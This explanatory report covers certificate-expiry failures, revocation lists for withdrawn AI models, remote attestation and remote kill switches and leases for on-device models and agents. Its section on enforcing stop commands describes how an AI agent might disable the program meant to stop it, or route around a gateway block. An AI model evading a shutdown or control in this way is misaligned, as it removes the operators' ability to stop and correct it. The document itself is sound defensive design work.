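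Microsoft has paused the change on models with known problems, and some older PCs may never get it because their manufacturers no longer support them. The problem has its own entry in the international catalog of security flaws. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-21265* explains that the update depends on firmware that may have defects. An updated PC can also fail to start if its owner resets the firmware to factory settings that include only the 2011 certificates. The firmware then rejects a bootloader signed only under the 2023 certificate until someone restores that certificate.

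Linux is affected too, because Microsoft signs shim, the small program that starts many Linux systems on PCs. Red Hat had released a new shim, signed under multiple certificates, for all supported versions of its Linux by June 10, according to its *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026*. Existing systems could still start with the old shim.

The next deadline will have more visible effects. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that certificates that PCs use to recognize the Windows Update servers expire on May 17 and June 19, 2027. Supported PCs that haven't installed the necessary update by then will lose access to the service, and someone will have to install the update another way, such as by manual download. PCs on unsupported versions will lose access until their owners upgrade.

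### Chromecasts in March 2025

Google's second-generation Chromecast and its Chromecast Audio, which play video and music from a phone on a television or speakers, failed much more abruptly. Thomson reported in The Register that an intermediate certificate Google created to authenticate these devices expired after ten years, on March 9, 2025, at 16:44 UTC. An intermediate certificate links a device's own certificate to the root certificate. Once Google's expired, users could no longer send anything to their Chromecasts.

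*Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) reproduces the error message, which described the device as "untrusted" and gave outdated firmware as a possible cause. Many owners responded with a factory reset, which made things worse because they then couldn't set the device up again. On March 10, Google (2025) warned owners not to reset their devices, but several replied that they had already done so, following Google's troubleshooting guide.

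Google began distributing new firmware on March 13 and on March 17 declared the problem fixed for devices that users had not reset. Reset devices also needed a new version of the Google Home app, which reached all users on March 20, 11 days after the certificate expired. Google did not give the cause or the number of affected devices in its announcements. Users and independent researchers traced the cause, according to CyberInsider. One forum user guessed that about 100 million devices were affected.

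Before the repair arrived, some owners got around the problem by setting their phone's date to earlier than March 9. They could then add the Chromecast again, though at least one still couldn't play anything. This suggests that the phone checked the certificate's date during setup. Leaving the date wrong would have been a poor long-term solution, since other expired certificates would have seemed valid too.

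The Chromecasts could still download firmware, so Google repaired them remotely. If the update connection had depended on the expired certificate, the devices could not have downloaded the fix. A maker can avoid this by giving the update program a separate certificate and testing devices with their clocks set several years ahead.

### Firefox in March 2025

The root certificate that Firefox used to verify add-ons and other signed content expired on March 14, 2025. Mozilla had released repaired versions, Firefox 128 and version 115.13 of the long-term edition, eight months earlier, on July 9, 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Users of older versions also got a warning inside the browser. Mozilla's *Update before it's too late* said that some features would start to fail on January 14, 2025, and add-ons in March.

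According to Mozilla's *Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate expiration*, the expiration disabled add-ons in outdated versions of Firefox and might stop some streaming services from playing. These versions also stopped receiving current lists of harmful add-ons and revoked website certificates, so, as on the Windows PCs, an expired certificate blocked information about newer threats. Mozilla's notices don't give the number of affected users.

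On March 19, Mozilla added a note to its *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* saying that a bug had broken some older extensions even in updated browsers. A reader replied that their organization couldn't immediately move on from Firefox 51 because several of its applications required it. Many industrial devices are in a similar position, because their owners can't replace one program without testing everything that depends on it. According to TechSpot, an expired certificate had already broken many copies of Firefox in 2019.

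### What it would mean to revoke a model

Revoking the signing key is usually too drastic a way to withdraw a model. If a camera maker has signed twelve models with one key and one of them is flawed, revoking the key withdraws all twelve. Makers also usually withdraw a model because they discover after release that it makes dangerous mistakes, not because someone has stolen the key.

Guides to model signing say little about revocation. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add the model's version number to OMS signatures, but their introduction doesn't mention revocation, and neither does CoSAI's summary of its work on signing. The summary does recommend automated policies that reject models from untrusted sources. A company could extend such a policy to reject any model on a list of withdrawn models, but it would have to provide the list.

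Revoking a Sigstore certificate wouldn't help either, because devices rely on the log to accept the model long after the certificate has expired. A device could stop trusting the publisher's identity, but that would again withdraw all of the publisher's models.

A useful list would identify each withdrawn release and tell the device what to do about it. An entry might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

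```
Model:      machine-guard, release 8
Files:      weights.bin 6e1b, config.json a093
Withdrawn:  December 7, 2026
Reason:     often misses people who are kneeling
Action:     stop at once and alert the operator
```

The last line is needed because not every flaw justifies stopping the model. If a model occasionally misspells street names, the action could be to keep running it until a replacement arrives.

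For built-in models, the device maker is the obvious publisher of the list, provided its suppliers report flaws promptly. It knows which files it converted and installed, and its public key is already in the firmware. The company that trained the model may learn of a flaw first, but it may have a commercial reason to keep quiet, and it doesn't know every device that uses the model. A public hub can put a warning on the model's page and block further downloads, but this doesn't affect copies people already have.

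Open-weight models are harder to cover because each compressed copy has different hashes, so a list of the original files' hashes would miss them all. If whoever made a copy had signed a reference to the original, as CoSAI recommends at its second level of maturity, a device could check the list for the original instead. But whoever makes a harmful copy could omit the reference.

PCs of competing brands all use Microsoft's DBX revocations, which shows that several companies can share a revocation list. An independent organization could maintain a similar list for widely used models. Device makers would first have to build the organization's public key into their products and agree on what justifies withdrawing a model, which is harder to settle for a model's mistakes than for a flaw in a bootloader.

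### One withdrawn model on three cameras

Suppose a company makes cameras that stop a machine when a person comes too close. At 9 a.m. on December 7, the company adds release 8 of its AI model to its signed list of withdrawn models. Three cameras are running that release. One is always online and downloads the list every hour, another connects only on the first day of each month, and the third never connects.

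The first camera receives the new list by 10 a.m. It has to check the list after each download, because if it checked only at startup, it could keep using the model in its memory for months. After checking, it stops the model. If release 7 was sound, the maker can re-sign its files as release 9, and the camera can install them despite its version counter. Until then, the camera has to report that it can't detect people, and the machine should stay off.

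The camera that downloads the list monthly last did so on December 1. It next downloads the list on January 1, so it uses the flawed model for 25 days after the withdrawal. The maker could shorten this period by setting a maximum age for the list. The limit would work much like a lease, which is a permission to run that a device has to renew.

| Maximum age of the list | Always online | Online monthly | Never online |
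|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stops within an hour | Stops on January 1 | Never stops |
| 35 days | Stops within an hour | Stops on January 1, or on January 5 if that day's connection fails | Stops 35 days after the date of its factory-installed list |
| 7 days | Stops within an hour | Stops on December 8 | Stops 7 days after the date of its factory-installed list |

A limit of 35 days lets the monthly camera operate normally and still stops it if it misses a connection. Seven days looks best in December, but in the other months it would stop the camera on the eighth, even if the maker had withdrawn nothing, and leave it out of service for about three weeks. For the camera that is always online, seven days would be a sensible limit in case an attacker blocks its downloads.

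An age limit doesn't suit the camera that never connects, because it would eventually stop the camera even if its model were sound. Somebody has to bring the camera the new list, for instance on a USB stick. Anyone can do this, because the camera can verify the maker's signature on the list offline. But if a technician visits every October, the camera may use the withdrawn model for another ten months. The maker can write to the owner sooner if it knows who the owner is. A buyer who plans to keep such a camera offline should therefore register it with the maker and arrange in advance for someone to install urgent lists.

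## How an operator checks what a remote device is running

The maker of a factory camera can't see from a distance when the camera rejects a withdrawn model. The maker can query the camera for its release number, but an attacker who controls the camera's software can make it report "release 9" regardless of what is installed. Remote attestation uses protected hardware, which the ordinary software can't alter, to sign a statement about the software on the device. The operator checks this statement on a separate server.

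### From measurement to decision

For attestation, each boot stage not only checks the next one but also records its hash, called a measurement, in a place that later stages can't change. An operator can then check the device in five steps:

1. The server sends a nonce.
2. The protected hardware signs the nonce and the recorded hashes with its attestation key.
3. The server checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates to confirm that the key belongs to genuine hardware.
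4. It compares the nonce with the one it sent, and the hashes with a list of approved versions.
5. It passes the result to whoever has to decide what the device may do.

The IETF's architecture for this process is RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It defines the following roles, shown here for a camera that guards a machine.

| Role | Task | Example |
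|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The camera |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | The camera maker's server |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The factory's control system, which lets the machine run |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its key | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes of approved software | The camera maker's release team |

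The result can reach the control system by two routes. In the passport model, the camera sends its evidence to the maker's server, gets a signed result back and shows it to the control system. The camera can reuse the result for a while, so the machine keeps running if the maker's server is briefly unavailable. In the background-check model, the camera sends its evidence to the control system, which forwards it to the maker's server and gets a new result each time. The control system therefore also handles detailed information about the camera's software.

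### Catching a replayed answer

Suppose a camera runs the approved release 9 on Monday. The server sends the nonce 7719, and the camera signs it together with the model's hash, 5f2c. An attacker records the answer and on Tuesday reinstalls the withdrawn release 8, whose hash is 6e1b. The server now sends the nonce 3052.

| What the attacker sends on Tuesday | What the server finds |
|---|---|
| Monday's answer, unchanged | The nonce is 7719 instead of 3052 |
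| Monday's answer with the nonce changed to 3052 | The signature is invalid |
| A new answer from the camera's hardware | The hash is 6e1b, which is not on the approved list |
| A new answer from another camera that runs release 9 | Nothing wrong, unless the server checks which camera signed |

The last attack works because the other camera is genuine and its answer is new. To prevent it, the operator has to record each camera's key or identity at installation and accept only that camera's answers.

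Nonces are the usual way to prove that evidence is recent, according to *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026). Nonces work on devices without a clock, but the server has to send one to each device and remember it until the device answers.

With a signed timestamp, the device can send evidence without waiting for a request from the server. The server accepts the evidence if its age is below a set limit, say five minutes, which has to allow for differences between the device's clock and the server's. The protected hardware needs a trusted clock, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments have no clock of their own.

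The third method uses epoch identifiers, which a central service sends to all devices and servers at regular intervals. Each device includes the latest identifier in its evidence. This suits a large fleet because the server doesn't have to track a nonce for every device. If the identifier changes every ten minutes and the server also accepts the previous one to allow for slow networks, it can accept evidence that is almost 20 minutes old. An attacker who delays the identifiers on their way to the server can make older evidence seem recent.

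All three methods date the signature, which may be much newer than the measurement. A camera that started on June 10 and has run ever since can sign its June measurements on December 7. If it also reports how long ago it took them, the server can calculate their greatest possible age:

```
age of measurement = time from sending the nonce to checking the answer
                   + time from measuring to signing
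                   = 2 seconds + 180 days
```

The server has to rely on the camera's hardware for the second figure. If 180 days is too long, the operator can restart the camera or have it measure its software again.

### Android's hardware-backed attestation

On Android, an app asks the phone's protected hardware to create a new key pair and passes along the server's nonce. The hardware returns a certificate for the new key that also describes the phone. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* lists the fields, of which these matter most here:

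| Field | What the server learns |
|---|---|
| `attestationChallenge` | The nonce it sent |
| `deviceLocked` | Whether the bootloader is locked |
| `verifiedBootState` | Whether the system passed its checks, and whether with the manufacturer's key or the owner's |
| `verifiedBootKey` | A hash of that key |
| `verifiedBootHash` | On phones that use Android's standard code, the VBMeta digest |
| `osPatchLevel` | The month of the installed security update |

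The VBMeta digest is a single hash over all the phone's signed partition descriptions, including those that other organizations sign. Two phones with the same digest have the same verified partitions. The Android Open Source Project provides a tool that calculates the digest from the factory software of any Pixel since the Pixel 3, so an operator can build a list of approved systems without asking Google for one.

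A list of keys is shorter but less exact, because one key can sign many versions. A server that uses such a list should also check the patch level, or it will accept an old version. GrapheneOS, a security-focused operating system based on Android, publishes a signed and dated list of its boot keys. Its *attestation compatibility guide* says that the list includes only devices that still get proper security updates for their kernel, drivers and firmware.

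The server must do all this checking itself. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns against checking on the phone, because a compromised Android system could fake the result. It also warns that an attacker with a genuine attested key can use it to sign another certificate containing a false description of the phone. The server should therefore read only the description closest to the root certificate.

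### When attestation keys leak

Someone who extracts an attestation key can sign any measurements they like, so a match with the server's approved list no longer proves what the device is running. Manufacturers of phones with Android 8 or later originally had to install a batch key from Google in the factory, and many phones shared each key. The Google Security Blog (2019) lists accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction as reasons to revoke a batch key. Revoking one also makes innocent owners' phones fail attestation.

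Google publishes a list of revoked and suspended keys, and servers should check every certificate in the chain against it. Answers forged with a leaked key pass this check until Google lists the key. It usually does so within several days of discovering the leak, but may wait longer if many phones are affected or can securely get new keys.

A newer phone generates a permanent key pair, and its manufacturer sends only the public half to Google (Bires, 2022, *Upgrading Android Attestation*). Once online, the phone generates attestation keys and asks Google to certify them, using the permanent key to prove its identity. The certificates generally last up to two months. If Google learns that a phone model is running compromised software, it can stop issuing certificates to those phones and resume after they update.

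Phones that launch with Android 16 or later use only this method. Google says key leaks affect only the factory method. That is true of leaks from factories and databases, but someone who broke into one phone's protected hardware could still misuse that phone's keys. Google could then revoke those keys without affecting other phones. The newer certificates also state roughly how many certificates were issued to the phone in the past 30 days, so a server can spot a phone that has requested thousands.

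Operators also need to keep the root certificates on their servers up to date. In February 2026 Google began moving newer phones to a different root certificate, and it planned to finish by April 10. After that date, a server that still trusted only the old root would have rejected genuine, up-to-date phones while still accepting older phones with factory keys.

### Including the model

The VBMeta digest doesn't cover downloaded models, and Android's attestation format has no field for them.

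An app developer can fill this gap for the app's own model. The app hashes the model when loading it, then signs the hash and the server's nonce with a key that the phone's hardware has attested. The key's certificate includes the app's name, version and signer. If the server's checks show an approved app on a phone with a locked bootloader and an approved system, the operator has good reason to trust the hash. But the app's identity comes from Android, not from the protected hardware. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running system could also make the app sign the hash of a model it isn't using.

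The operator can also attest the device first and send the model afterward. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2025) describes such a system for Arm processors. The phone starts a virtual machine that Android can't read, and the processor attests its initial contents. The provider sends the model only after this attestation, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. In tests with eight models, the protected virtual machine took at most 22% more processor instructions than an ordinary one. No chip supported the necessary Arm feature at the time, so the counts come from a simulator, and the effect on speed could be quite different.

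A measurement taken when the model loads can't detect later changes in memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* warns that an attacker may also change the weights as they move from storage to memory.

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks a language model repeatedly while it runs. It builds a hidden pattern, or watermark, into each layer of the model. After every 100 tokens (pieces of words) the model produces, protected software picks a few layers at random and checks their watermarks. For a 36-layer model, it checks four layers each time. If an attacker has altered four layers, a single check misses all of them 61% of the time, but ten checks all miss them 0.7% of the time. By the same formula, an attacker who altered just one layer would escape ten checks 31% of the time, though the system also monitors the model's memory for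 changes.

On an eight-core Arm processor running Android 13, the checks made the models 8% to 9% slower and used about 7% more energy. Running the whole model inside the protected area would have made each token take roughly six to seven times as long. The overhead of the checks is acceptable for a phone, but the design depends on a trustworthy operating system. It also blocks a bad model locally, so the device would have to send a signed report to inform an operator.

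### Proving which model produced an answer

Even finding an intact model in memory doesn't prove that it produced a particular answer. Malware on a camera could leave the approved model in place, ignore its output and report "no person" to the machine.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called proof of execution. It runs on microcontrollers, the small processors in sensors and simple cameras, and requires a protected area separate from the ordinary software. The server sends a nonce (a number used only once) and names the program to run. The program reads the sensor and runs the model while code in the protected area prevents other software from interfering. If the run finishes undisturbed, that code signs the nonce, the program's identity and the model's answer. The server can then detect an answer from a different model, another device or an incomplete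 run. It doesn't need the camera's picture, which might show people at work.

The added time on a small development board was 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, so delay is hardly an obstacle for devices of this kind. The guarantee holds only if the code in the protected area has no flaws, and it doesn't cover physical attacks. It also doesn't protect against someone holding a photo of an empty room in front of the lens.

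For language models, the added processing time depends on how often the device produces a proof. *PAL*M* (2026), whose tests didn't involve phones, reports that a proof for a single prompt added 43% to 64% to the processing time on three models, while one proof for a whole session added 4% to 11%. A phone maker would probably choose session proofs, or reserve single-prompt proofs for answers with serious consequences.

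Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes linking each answer to the model's entire history:

```
training data -> weights -> compressed copy -> deployment -> answer
```

Each arrow leads to a signed record that contains the previous record's hash. The compressed copy is optional. The deployment record links a signing key to the hash of the installed weights. The program running the model uses this key to sign a hash of each answer, along with the weights' hash, the time and a nonce.

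Sharif submitted this draft to the IETF as an individual on March 31. It expired on October 2 and isn't an IETF standard. Its example uses a data center processor, and the design would be awkward on phones because each installation has its own signing key, which the provider publishes and should replace at least monthly. For the 140 million devices with Gemini Nano, that would mean publishing at least 140 million new keys a month. The signature also proves less than a proof of execution, because a compromised program that holds the key can attach the approved weights' hash to another model's answer and sign it.

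Other 2026 drafts are narrower. Tsyrulnikov proposes a signed receipt for each answer, but only for two types of protected server. A February 2026 draft submitted to the IETF defines standard fields for reporting the integrity of an AI agent's model. These fields would fit into the RFC 9334 architecture.

### The fleet record

An operator needs a record of approved versions and of each device's last valid answer. For four cameras from the same factory, it might look like this three days after the withdrawal of release 8:

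| Camera | Last valid answer | Model | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 5 minutes ago | Release 9 | Nothing |
| Saw | 5 minutes ago | Release 8 | Keep the saw off and install release 9 |
| Lathe | 9 days ago | Release 8 | Send someone to look |
| Drill | 5 minutes ago | Unknown hash | Keep the drill off and investigate |

The lathe's camera may have a broken cable, or an attacker may be blocking its answers. The operator can't tell which from the record and shouldn't assume that the camera still runs release 8. An unknown hash can indicate tampering or a new version that the release team forgot to register. Registering the hashes before sending out an update avoids such false alarms.

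Measuring firmware and models separately keeps the record shorter. With three approved firmware versions and four approved models, the record needs seven hashes. If the camera reported one combined hash, the record would need 12, one for each combination. Some firmware versions and models may not work together, so the operator may still have to exclude a few combinations.

The record of approved hashes needs as much protection as a signing key, because an attacker who can add a hash to it can make harmful software look approved. The operator can also use the record to check whether a disable command worked.

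### Devices without protected hardware

Some old Android phones have only a software version of attestation. It produces certificates similar to those from hardware attestation, but signs them with a key published in Android's source code, so anyone can forge them. A server can recognize these certificates by their root and should treat them as unproven claims.

Most phones with protected hardware use an isolated part of the main processor, which resists remote attacks well and physical attacks moderately well. Some also have a separate security chip that resists both. Birkholz and colleagues mention simple devices, such as Bluetooth speakers, where a sturdy case may be the only real protection for the key. An operator can still collect version reports from such devices to plan updates, but shouldn't rely on those reports to find a device that an attacker controls.

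### The privacy cost of reporting

Attestation evidence can help attackers as well as operators, because it shows which devices run firmware with known flaws. It can also reveal something about the user, for example if it lists an app for a blood pressure monitor.

Android limits tracking in several ways. Each app gets a different attestation key, and the phone replaces these keys regularly. Google also splits the work between servers so that the server identifying the phone doesn't see its attestation keys. An optional identifier for system apps changes every 30 days. Permanent identifiers such as the serial number need a separate request, and the requester must already know them because the hardware only confirms whether they are correct.

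How much a device should reveal depends on its use. A factory operator has to know which cameras failed a check, but a bank usually needs to know only that its app is running on a genuine, updated phone. In cases like the bank's, direct anonymous attestation lets a device prove that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is.

Signed answers can also reveal what a user asked. Sharif's format can include a hash of the user's prompt to show which question the model answered. The hash hides a long, unusual prompt, but someone who obtains the record can hash a list of likely short questions, such as "Am I pregnant?", and look for a match.

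## How remote disable functions work

A remote disable function can stop a model over the network. This helps when, for example, a factory operator learns that the camera at a saw is still running a withdrawn model and the nearest technician may be hours away.

### Features and model versions

In January 2025 Apple disabled AI summaries of notifications from all news and entertainment apps on its devices. It kept the summaries for other apps but displayed them in italics. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* recounts that one summary, which appeared to come from the BBC, had falsely told some readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Apple first promised to make clearer that AI had written the summaries, then disabled them after more criticism.

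The change came with iOS 18.3, so an iPhone that stayed on an older version would presumably have kept summarizing the news. An ordinary software update disables a feature slowly, but it needs no special mechanism, and the signature on the update already protects it. Tesla also used an update in 2022 to disable a feature that let cars roll through some stop signs. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, a new software version would disable the feature from early February.

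Tesla had moved much faster a few months earlier. Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, it sent new firmware to cars in a test program for its driver-assistance software. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) explains that a communication fault between two chips disrupted the neural networks that process the car's video. Some cars miscalculated the speed of nearby vehicles, which could cause false collision warnings or sudden braking.

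Drivers began to report this on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla canceled the release on cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it turned off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. A device with a version counter can return to an earlier version only if the counter hasn't risen yet.

Google's Chrome browser keeps a language model on the user's computer and deletes it if a company's policy disables the feature, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome*. One participant in a developer discussion, *The LLM has suddenly become unavailable* (Li, 2026), suggests this policy as a possible reason for a missing model. Chrome also deletes the model when the disk is nearly full, so its absence doesn't prove that anybody disabled it.

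### Applications

In June 2010 Google remotely removed two apps from users' Android phones. Cannings (2010) explains in *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature* that a security researcher had written both apps as an experiment. They misrepresented their purpose but had no access to private data. Most users had already deleted them, so Google removed the remaining copies and notified each affected user.

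*Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* (Oberheide, 2010) is the researcher's own account. His app claimed to be a preview of a *Twilight* film and was downloaded about 200 times in its first day. In the background, it regularly checked a server for new code to run. Oberheide wanted to show that an attacker could spread a harmless app widely and wait for a flaw in Android to exploit. Google asked him to withdraw his apps from its store, and later that day the removal notices appeared on his own phone. He learned from Google that this was apparently the first time it had used the remote removal function.

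In March 2011, Google removed malicious apps from its store, remotely deleted them from affected phones, and sent out a security update, according to Fortune's *Google to throw the kill switch on malicious apps* (2011). Deleting an app doesn't recover data the app has already sent, and it may not reverse changes the app has made to the phone.

### Network access

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks. On November 3, 2026, CrowdStrike, a security company whose software runs on customers' managed computers, introduced an AI Kill Switch for agents. CrowdStrike's *AI Detection and Response* describes it as a way to cut off access to chosen models and providers at a gateway, a central server that relays agents' requests to models. The agent's code stays on the computer, but the agent can't generate its next step without a model.

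In its press release, quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), CrowdStrike also said that a defender can terminate an agent on the computer where it runs and prevent it from starting again. But according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), only the gateway block was available at launch, and the company gave no date for termination on the computer itself. CrowdStrike also lists blocking by type of agent as "coming soon". Until that is available, an administrator who wants to stop one kind of agent may have to block a model that other agents need.

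A gateway can't stop an agent that uses a model stored on the same computer, because those requests never leave the machine. Local models are the more important case for edge devices, so the planned termination function matters more there than the gateway function already on sale.

### Whole devices

In July 2021, looters took televisions from a Samsung distribution center in South Africa. Digital TV News' *TV Block Function implemented on Samsung TVs in South Africa* (2021) reproduces the company's announcement that it had activated a blocking function already present on all its televisions. When a stolen set connects to the internet, Samsung's server recognizes its serial number and disables every function. Lister notes in *Samsung TV Block Feature Prompts Debate* that Samsung had apparently never activated the function before. A thief who only wants to watch broadcast television could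 presumably avoid the block by never connecting the set to the internet.

Phones had a harder problem, because thieves could erase a stolen phone and sell it as new. Qualcomm (2014) announced a defense called SafeSwitch, which lets owners lock a lost phone remotely and unlock it if they find it. The phone's hardware verifies each command, which makes it harder for an attacker to lock someone else's phone or unlock a stolen one. According to Qualcomm's *Snapdragon processors address mobile security with smartphone kill switch*, SafeSwitch acts before the operating system starts and is designed to detect attempts to wipe the phone.

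Phone makers and mobile carriers decided whether to offer Qualcomm's SafeSwitch, and some of its remote functions needed another company's service. An owner whose phone had the right Qualcomm chip therefore might still be unable to lock it.

### Inside a disable command

For the camera at the saw, a command might look like this:

```
Number:     58
Device:     saw camera
Action:     stop machine-guard, release 8
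Then:       keep the saw off and alert the operator
Issued:     December 10, 2026, 9:00 UTC
Signature:  (made with the operator's command key)
```

Someone must first authorize a remote disable. In CrowdStrike's system, an authorized administrator triggers the action and an audit trail records it. Software can detect suspicious activity, but a human must decide whether to cut off or reinstate an agent, as Subin (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*. An automatic system would react sooner, but one false alarm could stop a whole factory. A sensible compromise is to let software stop a single device and require a person's approval for anything larger.

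The operator should sign commands with a different key from the one that signs models. The model key can stay offline between monthly releases, but someone may need the command key at any hour. A thief who steals the command key can stop cameras but can't install a harmful model on them.

A signature doesn't prevent replay, in which an attacker records a valid command and sends it again later. Suppose command 58 stops a camera's model, command 59 lets it run again after a repair, and command 60 stops it a second time. An attacker could resend command 59 to cancel the second stop, or resend command 58 to stop the model when it is working properly. To block both attacks, the camera needs a counter like the one for model versions, but it must also reject a command whose number equals the last one accepted. Stop and resume commands must share one counter, or an old resume command could still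 work.

Stop commands and resume commands need different expiry rules. A camera that has been offline for a month should still obey a stop command issued during that time, but permission to resume should expire within minutes or hours because the reasons for granting it may no longer apply.

The disable command must then reach the device. Oberheide describes how Android phones in 2010 kept a connection to Google's servers open by sending regular messages, and reopened it after moving to another network. When a user pressed "Install" in the app store, Google's server sent an instruction over this connection, and the phone downloaded the app. The removal command used the same connection and the same component on the phone. Because people use this connection every day to install apps, a fault in it will be noticed before an emergency.

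Oberheide worried that anyone who could interfere with the connection between phones and Google's servers, or who took over the servers, might be able to send phones false instructions. Signing each command with a key that isn't stored on the delivery server reduces this risk, because an attacker who controls the server still needs the key to create a valid command.

A message sent to a disconnected device may get lost. The server should therefore keep the latest command for each device, and the device should fetch it every time it connects. Similarly, Samsung's server checks a television's serial number when the set comes online.

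### Restarts and acknowledgments

If the camera holds the stop command only in working memory, a worker can cancel it by unplugging the camera. The camera should write the command to permanent storage before it stops the model, and check that storage at every start before it loads any model. A factory reset must not erase the stored command. Samsung avoids part of this problem by keeping its list of stolen televisions on its server. A reset doesn't normally change a television's serial number, so the server can block the television again when it reconnects.

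The operator also needs confirmation that the model has stopped, not just that the command arrived. The component that stopped the model should check that the model is no longer running, then sign a reply containing the command number and the result. The command number prevents an attacker from passing off an old reply as a new one. If no reply comes, the operator has to assume the model may still be running on the camera.

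Reports from devices also show how much work remains. By October 29, 2021, four days after Tesla began to distribute the corrected firmware, all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had installed it or a later version. That is an excellent result for a car recall, but the same number of missed updates in a fleet of industrial robots might still require someone to visit 17 sites.

Confirming that an agent has stopped does not show what it did beforehand. Slashdot quotes the Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik, who compares CrowdStrike's function to an emergency brake and says it is not "a rewind button". The agent may already have sent messages, changed records or started payments. The operator has to check these separately, which is easier if the device keeps its logs when it disables the model.

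### What should carry out the command

The component that enforces a stop should be outside the program it stops, because a frozen program can't process a command to close itself, and a program under an attacker's control can report that it has stopped while it keeps running.

| What the operator stops | What can enforce it | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature | The app or operating system that provides it | An old version that the owner never updates |
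| A model | The runtime that loads it | An app that contains its own copy of the model |
| An application | The operating system or app store | An altered operating system |
| Network access | A gateway outside the device | A model on the device, or a second connection |
| The whole device | Boot code or a security chip | Staying offline, if the command has to arrive first |

AI agents make this separation more important. CrowdStrike's press release, as quoted by Slashdot, describes agents as programs that look for another path when they hit an obstacle. If an agent has administrator rights on a laptop, and the program meant to stop it runs there with the same rights, the agent may be able to turn that program off. It could do this without any hostile purpose, just because the program was blocking its task.

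In September, CrowdStrike argued that security software can monitor everything an agent does only from the computer itself. Its first kill switch nevertheless acts at the gateway. An agent on a laptop can't easily tamper with a gateway on another machine, but the gateway can monitor only the traffic that passes through it. Software on the laptop can also stop local programs, but the agent may be able to tamper with it because both run on the same machine. CrowdStrike (2026) presents the current kill switch as a foundation for coordinated controls in several places, which seems the right direction.

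For the saw, the enforcing component can be a simple, separate controller that cuts power to the motor unless the camera sends it a valid signal several times a second. The controller doesn't need to process images or run a model. If the camera crashes, loses power or carries out a stop command, the signal ends and the saw stops.

### Pushed commands and leases

That controller stops the saw when a signal fails to arrive. A lease works the same way over hours or days. The device regularly requests a new signed permission to run, and the operator's server disables the device by denying the request.

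A pushed disable command can take effect within seconds, but only on a connected device. A lease expires unless the device renews it, so it also disables the model on a device that nobody can reach. However, every healthy device then depends on the operator's server to renew its lease.

| Situation | Pushed command only | 72-hour lease only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device is connected | It stops within seconds | It stops within 72 hours | It stops within seconds |
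| The device is offline | It stops when it reconnects, if ever | It stops within 72 hours | It stops within 72 hours |
| The server is down for three days | Healthy devices keep running | Healthy devices stop | Healthy devices stop |

Chrome deletes its built-in model if the user hasn't met certain eligibility criteria for 30 days. These can include whether anyone has used the model and whether the computer can still run it. The rule resembles a lease, but its purpose is housekeeping, and nobody has to grant permission for the model to keep running.

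### How long a lease should last

The length of a lease (L) and the time between renewals (r) determine how the lease behaves. If L is 72 hours and r is 24 hours, for example, a camera requests a new three-day lease every day.

The camera renews its lease on Monday at noon, and the new lease runs until Thursday at noon. A minute later, the operator decides to disable the camera. On Tuesday at noon the camera requests another lease and the server rejects the request, but Monday's lease is still valid, so the camera runs until Thursday at noon. It would have stopped at the same time if someone had disconnected it on Monday afternoon. The longest time to stop the camera is therefore the lease length, L, whether or not the camera is connected.

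Now suppose that nobody wants to disable the camera, but the server fails just before the renewal due at noon on Tuesday. This is the worst time for an outage to start, because the camera has used 24 hours of its lease and has 48 left, the least it ever has when renewals run on schedule. If the server returns before noon on Thursday, the camera renews its lease and keeps running. Otherwise it stops, even though nothing is wrong with it.

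```
longest time to stop a device            = L     = 72 hours
shortest outage that stops healthy ones  = L - r = 72 - 24 = 48 hours
```

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Each renewal replaces the old lease with a new one of full length, which starts at the moment of renewal.
- After a failed renewal, the camera tries again every few minutes.
- Its clock is correct, and nobody can set it back.
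- It checks the lease continuously, including while the model is running.
- The server stops renewing as soon as the operator decides, and the camera needs no extra time to stop safely.

A camera with a 72-hour lease may run for 74 hours if its clock is two hours slow. The retry schedule matters even more than the clock. If the camera waited a full day after each failed attempt, an outage of little more than 24 hours could make it miss both Tuesday's and Wednesday's renewals. Its next attempt would come just as the lease ended, and any delay would stop the camera.

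A 48-hour outage would stop only the cameras that were about to renew when it began. If renewals are spread evenly over the day, a 60-hour outage would stop half the cameras and a 72-hour outage would stop all of them. Makers should spread renewals out anyway, to avoid a daily rush at noon.

The same reasoning shows why a lease alone is too slow for emergencies. A camera that renews on schedule always has at least 48 hours left, so it would keep running for at least that long after the operator decides to stop it. If the server answers a renewal request with a signed stop command instead of a plain refusal, connected cameras stop within r, or 24 hours. A pushed command stops them within seconds, and the lease is then needed only for cameras the command can't reach.

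| Lease (L) | Renewal every (r) | Longest time to stop | Shortest outage that stops healthy devices |
|---|---|---|---|
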